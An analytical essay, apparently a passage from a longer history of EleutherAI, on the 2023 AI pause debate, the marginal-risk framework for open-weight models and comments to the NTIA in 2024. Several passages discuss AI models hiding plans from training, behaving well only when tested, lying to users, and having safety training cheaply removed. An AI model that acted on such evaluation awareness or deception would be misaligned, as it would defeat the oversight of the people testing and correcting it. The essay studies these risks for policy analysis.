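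In an autumn post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe wrote that in a saner world, all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would already have stopped. They put the chance that everyone dies if it continues at more than 10%. Most of the post attacked people in AI safety who, they claimed, privately believed progress should stop but publicly supported something weaker, which Leahy and Gabe called lying for personal gain. Their latest example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

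Commenters made two good objections to Leahy and Gabe's charge of dishonesty. First, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and is dishonest only if they hide that they want $20. Second, many people at the laboratories and foundations may not have believed the claim, in which case Leahy and Gabe were treating disagreement as deceit. The charge did not fit Belrose, who had said publicly that she thought a pause would do harm.

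Leahy's later career has followed these views. He closed Conjecture in 2026 and is now the US executive director of ControlAI, the campaign group for which Miotti and Wasil wrote. According to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, he has briefed the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

### Leahy and the board

When Leahy stepped down as an organiser in March 2023, he wrote in EleutherAI's announcement that alignment was far from solved and that he was needed elsewhere. He handed "full control and responsibility" to friends he trusted. He was to have a seat on the planned board of directors, but The NonProfit Times described it as a seat on a board of advisers, which would have given him no vote.

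Leahy is not among the directors listed in the 2024 tax filing that Siviq republishes. Charities must name on the form everyone who served as a director at any time in the year, so he must have left before January 2024, if he ever took the seat. He may have been a director of the institute while he was campaigning for a halt in 2023, but he had no vote on its board when it wrote to the US government about open-weight models in March 2024.

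### Belrose's argument against a pause

Belrose wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) for an Effective Altruism Forum debate prompted by the pause letter. She put the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. She expected a pause to weaken alignment research, make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely, and push research underground or into countries with laxer rules. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt republished the essay on his blog as a viewpoint worth engaging with, without endorsing all of it.

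She argued that engineers need to watch a complicated system fail, correct it and try again, because nobody gets one right the first time. During a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align quite well. She cited the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and, in her view, their theories came to little. She singled out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would make its own submission to the US government on open models in 2024, and wrote that it had since admitted failure.

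This history supports her less than she suggested. Researchers had no capable language models before 2020, but during a pause they would still have had GPT-4 and everything below it. Outsiders had also barely begun to study models of that strength, because OpenAI did not release the weights. Belrose's own team worked on open models much weaker than GPT-4, so a six-month pause would hardly have affected its experiments. Independent researchers lacked access to the strongest existing models, as EleutherAI kept telling lawmakers. Her argument is stronger for researchers inside the companies, who could work directly on those systems.

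Following the researcher Paul Christiano, Belrose called an AI system aligned if it tries its hardest to do what its operator wants. Users can trick GPT-4 into saying harmful things, but she classed that as a lack of robustness, because people with good intentions can be manipulated too. By this definition, a perfectly aligned model does what a terrorist asks if the terrorist is its operator. Filters and monitoring are meant to prevent that, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Belrose was optimistic that AI would not turn on its operators, but this gives little reassurance about misuse, the main worry about published weights.

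### Whether neural networks are black boxes

The pause letter had described the largest models as unpredictable "black-box models". Leahy similarly told Greenberg that a neural network is a list of billions of numbers and that he could not explain why it gave a particular answer. Belrose argued that an artificial network is a white box because researchers can read and change every number in it with almost no effort, whereas brains are black boxes because no one can observe most of their activity or adjust the connections between neurons.

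Her argument relied most on gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights during training. It calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would reduce the model's error. Parents can't do anything like this to a child, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. She thought the brain's own reward system works a little like gradient descent, and its simple signals reliably produce empathy and parental feeling. So she saw no reason why the much more elaborate signals used on AI should fail.

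Leahy and Belrose used "black box" in different senses. Leahy meant that nobody can explain what a model's weights do, while Belrose meant that anyone who has the weights can change them in a chosen direction. Both points are true, because a researcher can push a model towards better answers without knowing how it arrives at them. Belrose's argument also supports open-weight models more strongly than she claimed. Users of a closed model cannot see its weights, so GPT-4 was a black box in both senses to nearly everyone outside OpenAI.

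Belrose's boldest claim was that if an AI system were secretly planning to kill its makers, gradient descent would notice and would almost surely make this less likely. That is too strong as stated, because gradient descent corrects errors on the training examples, and a plan that never alters the model's output during training produces no error to correct. Belrose also argued that training tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and that a secret plot uses up part of the network without improving its score. This makes hidden plans less likely but does not rule them out.

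One commenter argued that training rewards planning and gathering knowledge, and that a system good at both might come to treat power as useful for whatever goals it has. The commenter did not think the interpretability methods of 2023 could reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that had learned to behave well only in training. Another commenter, who sided with Belrose, proposed deliberately training a model to betray its partners in a game, then counting how many rounds of new training it took to remove the tendency.

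Belrose replied to a related objection, that training only teaches a model to play a nicer character without making it adopt its makers' goals. She wrote that adopting a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how well training carries over to them. She thought researchers already knew a fair amount about this but should study it more, and she added in the comments that language models had so far carried their training over well. Her reply makes the problem more tractable, because researchers can measure how a model behaves in unfamiliar settings. It leaves open whether a system much more capable than GPT-4 would keep behaving well, and one critic suspected that GPT-4 was still too simple to have the worrying kind of goals.

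EleutherAI's safety researchers now study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model with that ability could pass its tests and behave differently afterwards, which is the case Belrose's critics had in mind.

### The pause governments would actually impose

In the last part of the essay, on politics, Belrose asked readers to compare a world without a pause to the pause that real governments would impose, rather than an ideal one. She thought every country would be tempted to stay out, or to sign and cheat, because advanced AI promised large economic and military advantages. She argued that laboratories in pausing countries would secretly train models on foreign hardware, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would move abroad or work remotely for employers there. She also warned that enforcement could turn violent, quoting Eliezer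 Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

She also warned of a hardware overhang. Most proposals would stop the training of stronger models but let chipmakers keep improving their chips. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all the added computing power at once, and capabilities would jump. She thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe came from such jumps, because people would have no time to notice and fix faults, and no slightly weaker, well-tested systems to help them.

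The arithmetic is right, but at the same rate chips would improve by about 15% in six months, the minimum pause the letter called for. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a decade-long moratorium but a weak one to the letter's minimum. The objection also depends on chips improving as fast when nobody could use them to train larger models, and a ban might well reduce the demand that pays for better chips. Belrose did expect a short pause to be hard to end neatly, because there would be a political fight over the date and rivals abroad would add pressure to lift the pause hastily.

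A commenter objected that a national pause was only a stop-gap to gain time for stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does not justify assuming it will lead to a global one, and asked whether it would be worse than no pause if it did not. A reader of the republished version objected to her starting point, arguing that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who accepts that AI does has already met much of the burden of proof. That seems right to me about the burden of proof, but it does not show that a pause would reduce the risk, which is what most of the essay is about.

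Belrose later clarified that she had two separate objections. She doubted that a global pause could be achieved, and she would have opposed one even if China, for example, had been ready to sign, because the government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. For the second objection, she relied on Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, another essay in the debate. Barnett divided past moratoriums into those that scientists or governments soon lifted, such as the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering, and those that became indefinite bans. He thought an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one. His objection applies more to a permanent cap on computing power than to the March letter.

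By early 2024 Belrose was also leading the website optimists.ai, according to *Nora Belrose*, an index entry for the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the pause essay she did not argue for releasing model weights, but her fear that a few AI systems might suddenly hold immense power resembles EleutherAI's complaint that a few companies control the technology.

### The institute's position and the common ground

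EleutherAI's requests to lawmakers in 2023 were about exemptions for open developers, public computing power and copyright. A supporter of a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 could have agreed with them as easily as an opponent. Belrose's confidence that alignment was going well was her own view. The institute's mission statement is more guarded and calls the technology potentially dangerous.

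Leahy, Belrose and the institute all wanted more alignment research. Leahy told Greenberg that understanding neural networks was a solvable problem, and guessed that the world's best physicists could do it in ten years if they gave up string theory. The institute planned more projects on alignment and interpretability for 2023. Its chief engineer, Shivanshu Purohit, told The NonProfit Times that he was especially excited about eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model internally represents as true, whatever it tells the user. He wanted the method to work even on models capable of lying to people, the kind of failure that worried Leahy.

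Leahy wanted developers to stop until researchers understood the systems, but Belrose thought researchers would learn to control stronger systems only by working on them.

Biderman reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. She and Belrose had presented recent work to the foundation, including methods for reading a model's predictions while it is still processing a text. Spread evenly, the grant comes to about $870,000 a year, a little under a third of the institute's income in 2024. Leahy and Gabe had named Open Philanthropy as the centre of a group that they believed was hiding its support for a halt. Leahy also wanted this research done, and one of the best-known opponents of a pause directed it.

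## Early 2024: measuring the added risk of open models

EleutherAI's founders had defended the release of their models by pointing to what people could already do without those models. In February 2024, 25 researchers proposed a method for making this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). They defined marginal risk as how much publishing a model's weights adds to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow. By this measure, a model's explanation of the biology of a dangerous virus adds no risk if Wikipedia has the same explanation.

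The paper came out while the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was collecting comments on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required the department to report on them. EleutherAI used the idea of marginal risk in its comment in March 2024, and the NTIA used it in its report that July.

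### EleutherAI's part in the paper

Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron are among the 25 authors and list EleutherAI as their affiliation. A notice on the first page says that the views are not necessarily those of the authors' employers, so the paper is not an EleutherAI position. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford led the work, including Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, whose transparency index Biderman and Skowron had attacked four months earlier.

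EleutherAI's influence is clearest in a table of research that depended on open models, which draws on a list Biderman had compiled in November 2023. The table lists 11 studies, on subjects from removing a model's safety training to comparing language models with brain scans. EleutherAI made three of the eight models the studies used, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia.

Other authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, so several had an employer with a stake in open release. These ties are a reason to look closely at who has to prove what under the method, though they don't make the method wrong.

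### What publishing the weights changes

Kapoor and colleagues listed five ways in which an open-weight model differs from a closed one. More people can get it, even when the developer tries to limit who has access. In March 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted a licence, but the weights soon leaked. Users can also customise an open model much more freely, by fine-tuning it or shrinking it to fit a smaller machine. They can run it on their own computers, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to anyone else.

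Regulators worry about the other two differences, which are that a developer can neither recall the weights nor monitor how people use them. Companies that host open models for customers know which models they are running and could help with monitoring, but nobody monitors models run on private computers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example of the difference. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

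Kapoor and colleagues noted that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards too, if its developer lets them fine-tune it, though the developer still sets the terms.

### The six steps

The method comes from computer security, where analysts write down who might attack a system and how before judging its defences. Kapoor and colleagues asked anyone who warns about a misuse of open models, such as scam emails tailored to their victims, to work through six steps.

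1. Specify the threat. The analyst says what the misuse is, who would commit it and with what resources, because a lone scammer works differently from a spy agency.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already send such emails without open models, and the analyst needs to know how much harm they do.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and laws against fraud.
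4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The question is whether open models let scammers do something new or get past those defences. A filter may catch a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. Judge how hard the new risk is to defend against. Defences can adapt, sometimes with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve.

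The fourth step requires a baseline. The analyst can compare the world after an open release either with the world as it is or with a world in which the developer offered the same model only through its own service. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, since the safeguards on closed models also fail.

### Searching for flaws in software

They worked through two cases themselves. In the first, an attacker uses a language model to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. They also had fuzzers, which are programs that find flaws by feeding software unexpected input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins that can help automate the search. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, put several layers of protection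 around a system, and pay outsiders who report problems.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether those tools ran on open models. A closed model would not clearly have stopped an attacker either, because programmers routinely ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Both ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 found a recently disclosed flaw when given the code that contained it. Defenders were also using language models, for instance to increase the coverage of a widely used fuzzer.

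They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They stated that this assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Those assumptions have not held up well. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AI agent finished ahead of about 95% of the teams in one large hacking contest in 2025, and underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. This does not show that open models are to blame, since the tools may run on closed ones. But a finding of low risk from early 2024 can't be applied to the models of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues made the same point about improving capabilities. A developer who released weights because of that finding could not take them back once it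 no longer held.

### Sexualised images of real people

The second case was the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. The culprits are mostly individuals or online groups, and the victims are people they know or public figures. People were already doing this with Photoshop before foundation models, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram, built on cruder technology, had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences were weak because the software was already widespread, though social media platforms could limit the images' circulation and a nonprofit coordinated takedowns.

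The evidence of added risk was strong here. Over the previous two years, people had used open models to make vast numbers of these images. They could fine-tune a model on one particular person, and once someone shared the result, others needed no skill to use it. Developers of closed image generators could enforce rules against this, but users of open ones easily got round such rules. There were several documented incidents with real victims.

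Kapoor and colleagues also thought it generally infeasible to stop the models spreading, because many run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They wanted action against models specially tuned for the purpose and against the distribution of the images. Several legislatures were considering penalties, but people share many of the images through anonymous or encrypted channels. Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would keep misusing the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

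Much of the trouble began with Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI, one of EleutherAI's main backers, had helped release in August 2022. Users quickly circumvented its filters. By the time anyone had good evidence for step four, it was too late to withhold the weights. The framework describes past harm well, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before any of that evidence exists.

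### How earlier research scored

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and graded it against the six steps. Only one covered all six, a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues. They showed that less than 1% of the child sexual abuse material on the forums they examined was computer-generated, that most of this came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and that people had disabled the watermarks meant to identify it. They also reviewed the legal and technical defences and their shortcomings.

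The other six left out at least one step or covered it only partly. Hazell clearly described the threat of scam emails but did not examine whether they would get past existing filters. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it through fake accounts, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was likely the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues studied whether open models could help people obtain pandemic viruses but did not compare the models with the information already available on the internet. Two experiments had since found that language models did not significantly increase access to such information.

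Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete grade did not mean a study was flawed. They had not required the studies to compare open models with anything, so a study that was not designed to measure marginal risk would naturally be graded incomplete. One of the studies, on cloned voices, dated from 2019.

The grades show, as Kapoor and colleagues concluded, that research was insufficient to settle the question for most kinds of misuse, but they don't show that the risk was low. The only one of the seven studies that completed all the steps found a real added risk that existing defences were not containing.

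### Who has to prove what

Biderman and 20 others, many of whom had co-written the paper, applied this finding to policy in a letter to the NTIA on 27 March, published by Stanford HAI (2024). They signed in a personal capacity, and Skowron was not among them. The signatories told the agency that it had too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, and that anyone who claimed open models posed special risks had to show how those models differed from search engines, Wikipedia and closed models. For misuse other than the two kinds of sexual imagery, they considered concern warranted but wrote that substantive requirements for developers "should be based on substantial empirical evidence".

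This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, as Nora Belrose had done in the debate over a pause. That is defensible, since restrictions would have immediate drawbacks for researchers. But a lack of evidence does not by itself favour release, because nobody can recall published weights if they prove dangerous, whereas a government can lift restrictions that prove unnecessary.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued more broadly against waiting, saying that the evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The Challenger space shuttle flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings, although nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of more than one in four. They also quoted Martin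 Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who opposed departing from existing regulation until policymakers understood the marginal risks of AI. Forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so his condition may never be met in time.

However, they conceded that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems. It does not justify postponing rules about process, such as registering large models, reporting risk assessments and disclosing incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The letter to the NTIA had also asked for more research funding and suggested disclosure requirements. The two groups agree on this much, and mainly disagree about what to do with powerful models in the meantime.

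Open models make that interval longer. The 2026 paper on open technical problems points out that their use is so dispersed that researchers struggle to track it, and therefore to study the risks. So open release makes the evidence the framework calls for unusually hard to collect.

### The moving baseline

Closed models improve every few months, and each new one changes what a would-be criminal can do without open weights. If the baseline is the present state of the world, the same open model can look dangerous in 2024 and harmless in 2026. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen define a "pre-AI" baseline, which holds the comparison at, say, the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every release can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable.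 They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

OpenAI used this method before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and they judged that it might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models without substantially advancing them. These results helped OpenAI decide to release the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version.

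That was a fairly strict test, because the rival models had received no such training. Wallace and colleagues also checked against a fixed limit, since o3 was below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. Even so, earlier open releases made this one easier to justify, and gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for the next release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model with everything available, because unsafe models are already widespread.

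The marginal risk of an open release also depends partly on how well other companies protect their closed models. The baseline for misuse is what a criminal can get out of a closed model despite its filters and monitoring, which may be much less than the model can do. A stronger closed model raises that baseline a great deal if its safeguards are easy to evade, as Biderman had told the Senate, but hardly at all if they work.

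*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in their safety policies. Some could relax their safeguards if a rival released a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues wrote that no aircraft manufacturer could persuade a regulator with such an argument. They added that relaxing safeguards in this way leaves total risk unchanged only if risk does not grow with the number of users and nobody can do more harm by combining two models than by using either one alone.

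They still thought marginal risk was a sensible measure in general. The absolute risk of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, and comparisons can be informative when absolute figures are not. Withholding a model that truly adds no risk also makes nobody safer. Most of the published criticism accepts this reasoning and asks for a fixed point of reference. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, holds that companies or regulators must first settle how much total risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries already use a stable baseline and defined limits.

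### Many small releases

If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 3% over the one before, there would be about a third more attacks after the tenth. A typical experiment wouldn't detect any single 3% increase. Such growth could easily go unnoticed under the *Intolerable Risk* recommendations, which define a "substantial" increase as greater than a detectable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about open-weight models in particular.

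A blunter version appears in *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI. Its author argues that if a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding another just as careless would not excuse it. The author adds that a developer can pass any marginal-risk test by taking smaller steps, and that with ten developers the small steps come ten times as fast.

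A commenter objected to the post's rough claim that one developer's share of the risk would be a third to a tenth of the total, and offered a calculation. In it, each developer has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe, and the first such system decides the outcome. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%. With three it is 89.3%, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points. The author accepted the correction, but the numbers also support the post's main point. A single developer working alone would create a 72% chance of disaster, so the same project adds a large risk if it comes first and very little if it comes third. Adding up marginal risks is therefore of little use unless someone also tracks the total.

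### Rare catastrophes

The framework is hardest to apply to harms that are very unlikely and very large. If the yearly chance of some catastrophe doubles from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the chance of ten years without one falls only from 99% to 98%, so no one could tell the two risks apart by waiting. But if the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the doubling adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. For this reason *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which favours marginal risk for dangers that predate AI, insists on stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

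Analysts can estimate such risks indirectly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into stages, estimates a figure for each from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how language models change those figures. This at least lets others criticise the guesses. The method works poorly for the risk of AI escaping human control, because that risk has no baseline without AI.

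In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues excluded "speculative AI takeover scenarios" from their analysis. They also acknowledged that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, similarly excludes loss of control because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The two organisations promise to add it if such evidence appears.

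There is also a positive argument for that exclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, the closed models' developers will have had six months to warn people and prepare. The argument depends on the closed models being safe, and according to the post, nobody currently knows how to align AI. The post treats human misuse as the more troubling risk.

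None of this answers advocates of a halt, such as Connor Leahy, who object to building the most capable systems at all. The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk added compared with keeping the model closed, so it leaves out the risk of building the model.

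## March 2024: the comment to the NTIA

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and recommend what the government should do about them. The NTIA held the consultation in February and March 2024. EleutherAI submitted its own comment and signed a joint letter with other organisations. Stella Biderman also signed the Stanford letter in her own name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger that advanced AI will escape human control, also responded and wanted a very different rule.

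### What the NTIA asked

Biden's order covered "dual-use foundation models". The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed in July, includes the definition. A model qualifies if it was trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

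A developer cannot take a model out of the order's definition by adding safeguards, which is sensible for open weights because users can train refusals away. However, the size requirement excludes models that do real harm. The NTIA treated models under 10 billion parameters as outside its remit, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion at the time had 3 billion. The sexualised images in which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest added risk therefore came largely from models that the order did not cover.

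EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and its largest Pythia model were big enough to meet the size criterion in the government's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but both were far weaker than GPT-4 and unlikely to excel at any of the dangerous tasks the definition covered. EleutherAI had more at stake as a user of other developers' models than as a developer of its own.

On 21 February, the NTIA (2024) issued its request for comment, and the Federal Register (2024) published it five days later with a deadline of 27 March. The agency named EleutherAI, along with Google, Meta and three others, among the developers whose public models had made the field increasingly open. It described the benefits of open models fairly warmly, including cheaper access for small businesses, medical discoveries, and closer scrutiny of AI in housing and criminal justice.

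The NTIA asked whether models as strong as the best closed ones would become widely available, whether anyone could regain control of weights after release, and how to balance innovation, competition and security. It also asked whether the executive order's threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, would stay useful.

Biden had not ordered any restriction on weights, but another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was considering export controls on AI models. Its head, Alan Estevez, had said in December 2023 that he had a team working on the question for large language models. Anyone in the world can download a published model, so a control on exporting weights would in practice ban their publication.

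The NTIA counted 332 written comments in reply.

### What EleutherAI argued

EleutherAI's comment was at least 24 pages long. The fullest published account of it is a paragraph in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The NTIA also quoted or cited the comment in four endnotes to its report. The Open Source Initiative campaigns for open-source software and chose which comments to feature, so its summary gives the main points of EleutherAI's argument but none of its concessions.

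The institute told the NTIA that restricting open-weight models would have serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. The first of several reasons it gave was that open models let the people close to where a model is used decide what it can do and which restrictions it should have. Biderman had similarly told the Senate that developers cannot judge every use in advance. The argument is strong for responsible organisations with unusual needs, but malicious users get the same control. The NTIA noted that removing the safety training from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model cost less than $200.

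The second reason was that someone who runs an open model can study what happens inside it while it works, whereas the user of a closed model sees only the output. EleutherAI's own researchers specialise in such study. Most organisations that use AI do not, and in 2024 even specialists could explain only a little of what they saw, so the benefit went mainly to researchers.

EleutherAI also wrote that users can examine how developers trained a model, especially the training data, for signs that it would be unsafe for a particular purpose. Users cannot do this with the weights alone, so the argument favours models that are open source in the strict sense, such as EleutherAI's own. In principle, a developer could also publish its data but keep its weights private.

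The last two reasons were that open models are cheaper to run, which lowers the barrier to entry, and that they suit users who must protect private data, for example in medicine, government benefits and personal finance.

The NTIA quoted the comment at greatest length on safety research. EleutherAI wrote that open weights allow many more people to research model safety than the few who work in company laboratories, and widen the range of people who can audit models. Its best example was a study of how language models memorise harmful or private text, by Carlini and colleagues, whose team included Google researchers. They wrote in an early version of their paper that the work "would not have been possible without EleutherAI's complete public release of The Pile" and its GPT-Neo models.

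This is impressive evidence, since Google had much stronger models of its own, but it is less relevant to the NTIA's question. The GPT-Neo models had at most 2.7 billion parameters, so a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered them. Researchers can learn a lot from small models, and the more they can learn, the less a restriction on the largest ones would hinder them. EleutherAI needed examples of safety research that required a very capable open model. The NTIA noted that the comment listed research that open models had facilitated, but did not reproduce the list.

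The summary does not give EleutherAI's reason for the other half of the claim, that restrictions would bring little benefit. The institute may have thought that open models were too weak to cause serious harm, that criminals could get the same help from closed models or the internet, or that foreign developers would publish equivalent models anyway. The first reason weakens as models improve, and the second depends on how well closed models are protected. The third could hold even if models improved and closed models were well protected, but it would support an international agreement as much as leaving weights unrestricted.

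### How far open models lag behind

The NTIA had asked how long open models take to match closed ones. EleutherAI replied that this is hard to predict because open models depend mainly on money that a few rich backers could withdraw at any time. EleutherAI had reason to worry, since the chief executive of its backer Stability AI resigned that month.

Other respondents gave more definite estimates of the lag. The NTIA quoted the Center for AI Policy's estimate of a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI's estimate of six months to a year. Stability AI wrote that open models had taken about eight months to rival GPT-3.5, while MIRI estimated approximately two years for the same model. Their figures differ because they chose different dates. MIRI dated GPT-3.5 to March 2022 and compared it with Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023. Stability AI compared it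 with Llama 2, which came out earlier, and seems to have counted from the launch of ChatGPT. The disagreement supports EleutherAI's view that nobody could measure the lag well.

MIRI concluded that open models might match the closed systems of early 2024 by early 2026. That forecast was too cautious if Astral Codex Ten's later estimate of a six-month gap between open and closed models is roughly right.

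EleutherAI's answer is awkward for its own side. If a few rich backers decide whether strong open models exist, restrictions might well work, because the government would have to influence only a few organisations. The answer also gives a reason to be careful with restrictions, because a government that repeals a ban cannot make the donors come back.

### The joint letter

On 25 March EleutherAI joined 22 other organisations and 24 academics in writing to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, drafted the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories ranged from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the National Fair Housing Alliance, and they included only points they all agreed on.

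They asked the government to base its policy on clear evidence of marginal risk and to consider the marginal benefits of open models. They conceded that openness is not always beneficial and "may exacerbate risks from AI" in some situations, though they did not name any. They opposed broad limits on publishing weights and preferred that the government enforce existing law against particular harms, such as civil rights violations.

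The signatories argued against export controls partly by pointing to the early years of the web, when the United States restricted the export of strong encryption in browsers. They called those restrictions a key inhibitor of international online trade. They also made a constitutional argument, that American courts had treated the source code of encryption software as speech and might do the same for model weights. The two rulings they cited give this argument limited support. One was withdrawn when the court agreed to rehear the case, as the signatories acknowledged in a footnote. Both concerned code, which programmers write and read, whereas weights are numbers produced by training that nobody can read as text. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued the following month that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights.

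### MIRI's comment

MIRI (2024) sent its ten-page reply on 27 March. It wrote that current AI systems probably could not cause a catastrophe, mainly because they were not capable enough. It wanted developers to publish weights only when they could be "confident that this will not cause significant harm", to set a precedent for later systems.

MIRI doubted that anyone could have such confidence about a powerful model. No method could reliably predict a model's abilities before training, or rule out an ability afterwards. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, through better prompts, extra software or fine-tuning. A model that passes its tests at release may therefore prove dangerous a year later, when anyone can have a copy.

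The comment described a convincing test. An evaluator would try to get the model's help with a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon, using every available means of improving its performance. If the evaluator got no meaningful help, and had good reason to think the model was not capable of more, its developer could consider it safe from that kind of misuse. The comment said outside evaluators should take part.

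Tests for models that might do harm by themselves would be harder, because a model may detect that it is being tested. MIRI pointed to an early example in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month. Researchers might one day look inside a model and confirm that it lacks an ability it would need to do harm, such as finding security flaws. But anyone with the weights could then add that ability by fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost of the original training.

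Read strictly, this standard would forbid nearly every release, because MIRI thought nobody could yet establish what a model is unable to do. But MIRI also wrote that the benefits to outside researchers were an important reason to make current models more open. Both statements can hold only if a rough judgement is enough for weak models. MIRI did not say how capable a model must be before a rough judgement is no longer enough, and a regulator would need to know that to apply the rule.

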